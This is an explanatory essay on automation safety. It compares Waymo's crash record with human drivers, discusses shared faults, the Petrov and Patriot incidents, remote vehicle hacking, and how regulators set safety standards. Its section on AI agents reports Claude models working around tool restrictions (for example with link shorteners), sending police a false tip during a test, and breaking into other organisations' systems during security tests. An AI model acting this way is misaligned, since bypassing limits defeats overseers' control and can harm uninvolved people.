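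Waymo has driven about that far, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that the company says was letting a pedestrian cross. Another car then hit and killed the motorcyclist and drove away, according to a local report relayed by Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026, another vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

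In each case, someone else's driving appears to have started the crash, according to the reports. But a comparison that ignores fault for other injuries should ignore it for deaths too. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If the two known by then are the only ones, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time.

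The evidence on deaths is therefore encouraging but falls slightly short of the usual standard of proof. The mileage needed to meet that standard also rises with each fatal crash. To be 95% confident of beating the human rate, Waymo would need about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes and about 352 million with three. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

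Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the company's own model of how everyone would have behaved. The reduction in serious injuries on real roads is better evidence, since many crashes that cause serious injuries would have killed someone at a slightly higher speed.

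### Is the comparison fair?

Much of the evidence depends on data from Waymo, and even IIHS had to use the company's mileage figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for that alone to explain its lower injury rate. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The wording of those reports is less reliable. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had hit the other, based on the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because the descriptions made the other driver sound responsible. Waymo's injury and airbag counts mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on who hit whom.

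Waymo's count of serious crashes may also be incomplete. Its figures imply only one in the Phoenix area, but both the motorcyclist's death and the Scottsdale crash happened there. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report that confirms the injury. The Scottsdale report may not have arrived in time, or the police may have rated the injury as less severe. Even if three serious crashes were missing, Waymo would have had six, 90% fewer than the expected 58.

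Another objection is that human drivers set far too low a bar (Streetsblog, 2026). Teoh and colleagues point out that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver might reasonably ask whether a Waymo is safer than they are.

No one has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can only be estimated roughly. In the 2020 IIHS study, incapacitated drivers and failures of perception accounted for a third of crashes. Removing a third of the crashes from the human benchmark leaves about 683 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 73% fewer. The adjustment should probably be larger for serious crashes, since drunk drivers cause a disproportionate share of them.

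Limiting the comparison to newer human-driven cars also changes the results little. The larger insurance study compared Waymo with human drivers in recent models, which have better safety equipment, and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

The choice of area matters more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice seems better for judging how its cars handle those streets. But Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still about 64% lower than the IIHS rate after correcting the latter for unreported crashes.

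San Francisco also had the smallest reduction in the IIHS study, with 35% fewer crashes overall. More than half of the police-recorded crashes involving human drivers there caused an injury, compared with less than a third in Phoenix. This suggests that police don't record many minor crashes in San Francisco, which makes human drivers look safer. For injury crashes alone, the reduction in the same study was about 76%.

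Critics also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz (2026)). The benchmark partly accounts for this by using human crashes from the same areas. But those areas get very little snow, so the results don't show how the cars would perform in it. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and it may not fully adjust for speed. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. If Waymo's cars use slower streets than other drivers in the same district, some of the reduction in serious injuries comes from the choice of road.

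Robotaxis are also often empty, so there are fewer people inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole result, because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%.

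Passengers don't benefit from the empty miles, however. If half of all robotaxi miles are empty, each mile with a passenger takes two miles of driving, and the injury crash rate per passenger mile is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. That would be the right comparison for someone who would otherwise drive their own car. Human taxis also drive around empty, so the adjustment would be smaller for someone who would otherwise take one.

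Driverless taxis could also add to traffic. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced without increasing the total number of injury crashes. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no driving, so any crash it leads to adds to the total.

### Other companies

Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. Other companies use different software and sensors, and decide for themselves when to remove the human driver. As IIHS notes, these companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

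Teoh and colleagues found 38 crashes in 2023 that involved driverless cars run by Cruise, a company General Motors owned, and that someone would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Human drivers in San Francisco, where most of these crashes happened, had 2.72 police-reported crashes per million miles that year. To match that rate, Cruise would have needed to drive about 14 million miles by October, when it stopped running driverless cars. For comparison, Waymo drove about nine million miles in all of 2023. By this rough measure, Cruise may have crashed more often per mile than human drivers, though the measure is harsh on Cruise because low crash reporting in San Francisco lowers the human rate.

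Cruise stopped running driverless taxis because of a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her too. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues think the dragging probably made her injuries worse. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but almost any human driver would have known that someone was under the car.

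Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of that year. The omission matters beyond this case because crash statistics for driverless cars depend on companies describing their own crashes honestly.

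Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car who could stop it. Crashes on supervised trips depend on the employee's attention as well as the software, so they can't show how safe the car would be on its own. Data on Tesla's partial automation have the same limitation, because a driver is supervising the car. A fair comparison with Waymo would need Tesla's driverless miles in each city and every crash that happened during them.

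### Waymo's recent failures

Some dangerous mistakes don't show up in crash rates because nobody got hurt. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta as children got off (Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes a pattern of similar violations that led Waymo to recall its software in December.

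The recall apparently didn't solve the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, and a proper comparison would need both rates. But the rule against it is simple and every driver learns it, and Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly after the company knew about the problem.

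Eleven days later, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a line of traffic and run across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was empty and going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says she had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The investigation is still open.

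Waymo says its car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury. But the company's comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped in the same distance from just under 16 mph. The school zone, where the limit was 15 mph, ended about 40 feet before the crash. A cautious driver who kept to that speed past a line of parents dropping off children might not have hit her, even with slightly slower reactions. The choice of speed is the kind of planning decision IIHS warned about in 2020, when it said driverless cars would need to go more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians.

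Driverless cars have had more trouble on freeways. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody crashed or got hurt. It suspended driverless freeway trips across the country for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

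Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its 82% reduction can't show how safe the cars are there. Freeways have no pedestrians or cross traffic, and human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on them than on city streets, so Waymo has less room to improve on human drivers. Stopping when the software can't handle a situation is also riskier at 65 mph than at 25. A car that stops on a city street usually just holds up traffic, but on a freeway the driver behind may have only a few seconds to avoid it.

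## Can automation cut everyday accidents and still raise the risk of a disaster?

A fleet of self-driving cars can crash less often than human drivers do and still repeat one mistake many times at once. When one human driver misreads the signs around a freeway construction site, the next will usually read them correctly. The Waymo cars that drove into one closure in 2026 probably all made the same mistake because they ran the same software.

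### Scattered mistakes and shared faults

Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, independently of one another. On average, one of them makes a mistake each day, and the chance that ten do so on the same day is less than one in a million. Now replace them with 1,000 identical machines that share a fault. On one day in 1,000, something triggers the fault and all the machines fail. On the other 999 days none of them do, so the average is still one failure a day.

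People's mistakes can also share a cause, such as ice or fog that affects many drivers on the same morning. But drivers differ in skill and caution, so some slow down.

Average death tolls don't show this difference. Two systems could each cause ten deaths a year on average. The first causes about ten scattered deaths every year. The second has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths and otherwise causes none. After a decade, the first will have killed about 100 people, so its danger is easy to measure. The second has about a 90% chance of killing no one in that time.

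A decade without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence about the second system's safety. Someone who initially thought its yearly chance of disaster was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% should now give the 1% figure a probability of 48%, down from 50%. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster.

By the same arithmetic, a machine can reduce everyday accidents and still do more harm overall. In an invented example, people doing a job cause 50 scattered deaths a year, and a machine cuts that to five but adds some chance of a disaster that kills 1,000.

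| Who does the job | Scattered deaths a year | Yearly chance of disaster | Average deaths a year | Chance of a decade without disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Machine with a small shared risk | 5 | 1% | 15 | 90% |
| Machine with a larger shared risk | 5 | 5% | 55 | 60% |

The machine with the larger shared risk causes more deaths on average than the people it replaced did, but in six decades out of ten it would cause 90% fewer.

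This limits what Waymo's good crash record can prove. Its 271 million miles are a large sample of ordinary driving, but if a fault appears only in a major earthquake, the record can't reveal it unless the cars have driven through one, and they may not have. The fleet's small size limits the damage, because a shared fault in a few thousand cars can hurt far fewer people than the same fault in 50 million.

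### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. He called these *normal accidents*. They happen in systems that are both complex (their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw) and *tightly coupled* (a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it).

*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains why Perrow thought better management could not solve the problem. Failures that spread fast require central control and immediate obedience, while those nobody has seen before require people on the spot who understand the system and can use their own judgment. An organisation that prepares for one kind of failure becomes worse at handling the other.

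*Machine Failing* (2024) cites a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had loaded data from a training tape at about the same time that a circuit briefly failed in a ground station. A designer might have planned for either problem alone but not for both at once.

Other researchers replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. They found that these *high-reliability organisations* study their small failures, defer to whoever knows most about a problem, and move authority up or down the ranks as the situation requires. If they are right, Perrow's dilemma is real, but organisations can manage it.

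Neither side is easy to prove wrong. Perrow's theory doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so it is consistent with a decade of few accidents or many. The opposing argument relies on good safety records, which are weak evidence about rare disasters. Aircraft carriers launch and land planes constantly, so their record shows that good organisation prevents ordinary accidents. But researchers chose to study these organisations because their records were good, and those records may have been partly luck.

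The reply is harder to apply to automation, because it depends on experienced staff who know when to depart from the procedure. Automation often removes those people or leaves them out of practice. *Machine Failing* adds that both theories start too late, after a system is in use. A study it cites of military aviation mishaps found that 70% to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage, before there are operators to train.

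### The false warning of September 1983

In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, and Soviet commanders feared retaliation. Three weeks later, just after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, according to *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons.

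Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors what the warning meant. Oko soon reported four more missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

Petrov later said that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Oko could detect bright flashes, but it couldn't assess whether an attack of this size made sense. Petrov could make that judgment only because he knew things about war that weren't built into the software.

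Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the missiles. He also described his decision as partly a gut feeling, so another officer with the same screen might have decided differently. One success can't show how often a human supervisor will catch a machine's mistake. People can also make the fatal mistake themselves, as they did with the airliner.

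### The Patriot shootdowns

Twenty years later, American crews supervising the Patriot air defence system did not catch its mistakes. The Patriot detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

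On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were too broad because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also didn't answer the automatic radio signal that tells friendly aircraft from enemies, because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show.

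The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Human approval therefore added no real check, and perhaps removed the time needed for the computer to correct the error.

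*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises the American investigators' finding that the Tornado's faulty equipment led the Patriot to misidentify the jet and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to get a second look before a Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes the procedure in *Patriot Wars*. Crews left the Patriots in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

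On 2 April, a false missile track appeared on the system, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at a command centre ordered the launchers to be made ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare them, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

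In the military's public summary, people decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's account an officer set off a launch he hadn't intended. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because the others agreed, and that the centre then ordered two missiles launched. The summary doesn't explain why operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. If the same interference misled both radars, their agreement was weak evidence that the jet was a missile.

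The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance and said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. It explained that such accidents were likely because allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30-day campaign, while only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending. If the system mistook one mission in 4,500 for a missile, it would raise as many false alarms as real ones. The board noted that a mostly automatic system suits a heavy missile attack, but recommended giving operators more control.

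The Patriots also engaged all nine missiles and hit at least eight, and none of the nine killed anyone. In 1991, a single Iraqi missile that got past a Patriot killed 28 soldiers. Patriots may therefore have saved more people in 2003 than the three they killed, though we can't know where the nine missiles would have landed.

Giving people more control doesn't always help either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with Aegis, a similar system on US Navy ships, whose crews learn to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. *Machine Failing* still partly blames the software, because its designers made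 too little use of what sailors knew.

Petrov, by contrast, had outside information that gave him reason to doubt the machine. The Patriot crews had little such information and little time to use it.

### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped and stayed where they were. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, but it is unclear how many were on the road.

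The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the street for answers.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises that to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the staff will take another hour to reach a new request. This level of staffing depends on cars needing help at different times.

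Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which may have cut some cars off from the remote workers who were supposed to help them. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it could matter which one moved first. Coordinating this is hard if remote workers deal with each car separately.

Waymo says the outage was the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible because traffic lights were out across the city. It had its cars pull over and paused the service to keep streets clear for emergency vehicles. Stopping is usually safe for a single car that can't handle a situation. But after an earthquake or during a large fire, hundreds of stopped cars could delay ambulances and people trying to escape, and some of the resulting deaths might not appear in a count of robotaxi crashes.

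### Attacks from a distance

An accidental shared fault needs something to trigger it, which may not happen at a bad moment, but an attacker can choose the moment. Past accident rates are therefore a poor guide to the danger of an attack.

In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet from miles away while a journalist was driving it. They cut its power on a highway and later disabled its brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Two years later, researchers from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro showed that an intruder could make a factory robot move inaccurately and give its operator false information about whether it was safe to approach.

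Medical devices have similar weaknesses. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that someone nearby could have reprogrammed by radio. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed this way. Because an attacker had to be near the patient, this weakness would have been much harder to use for mass harm than the one in the Jeep, which attackers could exploit over a mobile network.

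People looking for weaknesses found all of these problems. Their findings show that someone could take control of such machines, but not how many people are able and willing to do it to kill strangers.

### AI agents on real websites

AI agents mostly work with websites and files, so their mistakes have so far been less dangerous than those of cars or missiles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one test, a model that was supposed to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits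 During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. In most of them, a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Several different models, for example, used link-shortening services to get past a limit on one of their tools. The same behavior would be dangerous if the restriction were there to protect someone's life. A factory worker who defeats an interlock endangers himself and perhaps a few colleagues, but a behavior that comes from training can appear in every copy of a model.

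Anthropic had already reported more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found nothing else as severe.

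Dividing the four cases by 481 million records would not give a meaningful failure rate, because fewer than 2% of those records showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. The models also ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's public versions. These incidents are some evidence of how agents behave when a restriction blocks them, but they are of very little use for estimating how many people agents might hurt.

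### Can one repair fix every copy?

One advantage of a shared fault over scattered mistakes is that engineers may be able to remove it from every machine at once. A human driver who learns how to handle a dark traffic light doesn't pass that skill on to the city's other drivers. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about power cuts. Anthropic likewise responded to its agents' behaviour by cutting off live internet access for all its internal tests.

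How much this helps depends on whether a small failure comes before the large one. Suppose that in the system with a 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, the fault would cause a minor incident first nine times out of ten. The yearly chance of disaster would fall to 0.1% if engineers always noticed and repaired the fault in time, but only to 0.55% if they managed it half the time.

Organisations often fail to act on such warnings. The radio system that should have identified the Tornado had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had got it properly fixed. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, until the same fault caused a second.

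Even a fix that is already written may not reach the machine in time. The Patriot that missed the Iraqi missile in 1991 tracked targets less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. The pacemaker update couldn't be sent over the internet, so each patient had to visit a clinic.

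Some software repairs fail because part of the problem is how people use the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers could too easily stop paying attention while the cars steered themselves. It sent all the cars an update over the internet with more prominent warnings. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could choose to ignore the update's safety features, and in April 2024 the US safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update itself.

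A safety fix can also introduce a new danger. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was meant to prevent another mistaken shootdown. If Hawley's account is right, that change led an officer to trigger one less than two weeks later by giving an order he thought was harmless.

The ability to update every machine is a shared weakness. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at hospitals and airlines. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to restart many of the computers by hand. Sending the update to a few machines first would probably have revealed the fault, because it crashed computers almost immediately. That precaution would not reveal a fault that appears only when the power fails across a city.

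## How safe must a machine be before it is given the decision, and who answers when it fails?

Every machine fails sometimes, and a shared fault can stay hidden for years. Regulators, hospitals and factory owners still have to decide when a machine is good enough to use, usually before anyone has enough experience to be sure.

### From "better than average" to "never"

The lowest standard with serious support is that a machine should do less harm than the average person. For self-driving cars, that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and crash twice per million miles, while impaired drivers cover the rest and crash 22 times per million. The average is then four crashes per million miles, so a self-driving car that crashes three times per million would crash 25% less often than average but 50% more often than careful drivers.

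A higher standard is that of a careful and competent person. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on changing the law, consulted on both of these standards and on a stricter one, a driver who never causes an at-fault crash. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about which standard to use, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

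Some researchers would go further and keep machines out of high-stakes decisions until the machines are far better than people. They think human supervisors will miss too many of the machines' mistakes.

Some people would not let a machine make a few kinds of decision, however accurate it was. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. One argument for such limits is that false launches are so rare that decades without one would prove very little. Better technology might eventually weaken that argument. A second argument, that a person should have to answer for a decision to kill, does not depend on how well the machine works.

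### What Britain chose

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two aims. Self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads must be safer with the cars than without them, even counting any extra traffic they create.

The government's draft safety principles, published in June 2026, require cars to match careful and competent drivers, not to beat them. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could save lives. It also wants to match the United Nations' rules for driverless cars, which set the same minimum. Countries adopted those rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

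The draft contains no numerical safety target, such as half as many crashes as human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and the department would have to authorise the car before the crash data existed. The department instead plans to judge how the car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. It expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

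That step in the argument is weak because a machine could pass a driving test without understanding many things that human drivers know and the examiner never checks, such as that a man waving both arms in the road is probably warning of something. The Act requires yearly monitoring and lets the government suspend a car's authorisation, but those measures work only after the car is on the road.

The main parts of the Act were not yet in force in June 2026. The consultation on the principles ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put them to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

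### How much safer do people want machines to be?

In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that cars could meet this one, so the 39% doesn't measure how many people want cars to be safer. People who answer consultations also tend to have stronger views than the general public.

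The government then commissioned six workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the standard. Their support grew once they understood that a careful and competent driver is safer than an average one. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety wasn't a priority for many people, but that making cars safer than careful human drivers could significantly increase support.

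These findings suggest that people would be reluctant to accept a machine that is just "safer than average", but they don't give a number that a regulator could use. People may also want different safety margins. A good driver may refuse a car that is only slightly safer than average because it would put them at greater risk than driving themselves. Someone who worries about a fault shared by many cars may want more than a low crash rate.

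### Does waiting for better cars cost lives?

The best-known argument for a low safety standard comes from *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the American research institute RAND. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled early and late release of self-driving cars in 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives in the short run in most of them, and in the long run in all of them.

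In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. By 2070, they have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States. In a second scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. People adopt these cars faster, over 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

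Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast self-driving cars improve or how many people buy them, so users supply those figures. A simpler version of the calculation shows which figures matter most. It assumes that there would be 40,000 road deaths a year without self-driving cars, and that the cars' share of miles rises steadily to 80%, over 40 years if they are released early and 30 years if they are released late.

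| What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 432,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 96,000 |
| Release in 2020, ban from 2025 to 2050, then return at 90% safer | 195,000 |

As in RAND's example, early release saves almost twice as many lives as waiting, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the cars' later improvement. If they stay 10% safer than human drivers, waiting saves more than four times as many lives as early release. Early release saves more lives only if the cars become at least 46% safer than human drivers by 2035.

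RAND's researchers thought self-driving cars would improve much faster if many people used them, because the software learns from driving, and *The Enemy of Good*, their full report, treats rapid improvement without wide use as implausible. Waymo's record casts some doubt on this. With a fleet of a few thousand cars in a handful of cities, it reached 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars may well need real driving to improve, but companies apparently don't have to sell mediocre ones to millions of people first. A company can start small and expand as its evidence improves, although a small fleet also saves fewer lives in the meantime.

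The ban in the table's last row represents a public backlash after an early crash. Kalra warned that such a backlash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably when the cars were between slightly safer than the average driver and nearly perfect. With these figures, early release saves more lives on average unless the chance of a ban is above about 63%. That assumes waiting carries no risk of a backlash, which favors waiting, since nearly perfect cars will also kill someone eventually.

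Human behaviour matters most when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If a car is 10% safer per mile and its owner travels 12% more, total harm rises slightly. If the car is 90% safer, travel would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit. RAND's model lets users include extra travel, but total harm also depends heavily on who buys the cars. If the first buyers are careful people who crash 30% less often than average, a car that is only 10% better than average will raise their crash rate by 29%.

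Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work. The arithmetic is easy to check in any case. It supports early release only if there is good reason to expect the cars to keep improving.

### Should supervision count?

The cars in RAND's model drive themselves, but many machines have a human supervisor. Some philosophers who draw on human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, argue against accepting a weaker machine just because someone will be there to catch its mistakes.

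1. People check a machine less when it is usually right.
2. Training and experience don't cure this, and two supervisors may each leave the checking to the other.
3. So a machine that is good but not excellent will often run without effective supervision.
4. In a high-stakes decision, it should therefore replace a person only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled expert.

Under this argument, poor machines can still be used in some cases. People stay alert when a machine is obviously unreliable, and it may still help them if it has information they lack. The dangerous period comes when the machine gets good enough for people to trust it but not good enough to work alone. A hospital that introduced a poor machine safely might not notice when the machine reached this stage.

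Another option is to split the task, so that the machine handles only the parts it does extremely well and the person has real work to do on the rest. New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, planned such a system for its two million claims a year. The software could approve simple claims but never reject one, and it passed anything doubtful to staff. A mistaken approval costs money, but no injured person loses treatment because of the software. A hospital could similarly let software move patients up the queue but never down, though moving too many up would delay everyone else.

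The first three steps fit the experiments on complacency, although people in those experiments still caught some of the machine's mistakes. The fourth step needs more support, because a machine that errs less often than a person can reduce harm even when no one supervises it. A large safety margin therefore has to be justified by other concerns, such as lost skill, shared faults or doubts about the test results. These concerns are much greater in a cockpit than in a breast-screening clinic, so it makes little sense to demand the same margin in both.

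Comparing the machine with an expert can also do harm where no expert is available. Suppose the best radiologists miss 10% of cancers, the doctors at a rural clinic miss 20%, and an AI misses 12%. A rule that the AI must beat the best radiologists would keep it out of the rural clinic, where it could cut missed cancers by 40%. It is better to compare the AI with whoever would otherwise make the decision. If the clinic could send its scans to the best radiologists, the AI should be compared with them too.

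### Fewer deaths, but different people

Total road deaths can fall even as the risk to some people rises. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple pedestrian deaths. In the United States, pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to 22,500, while total road deaths fell from about 40,000 to 22,500. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that the public would accept this, especially if the passengers were richer than the pedestrians.

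The same can happen in a factory, where a robot may spare operators a dangerous job but still require repair staff to go inside the safety fence.

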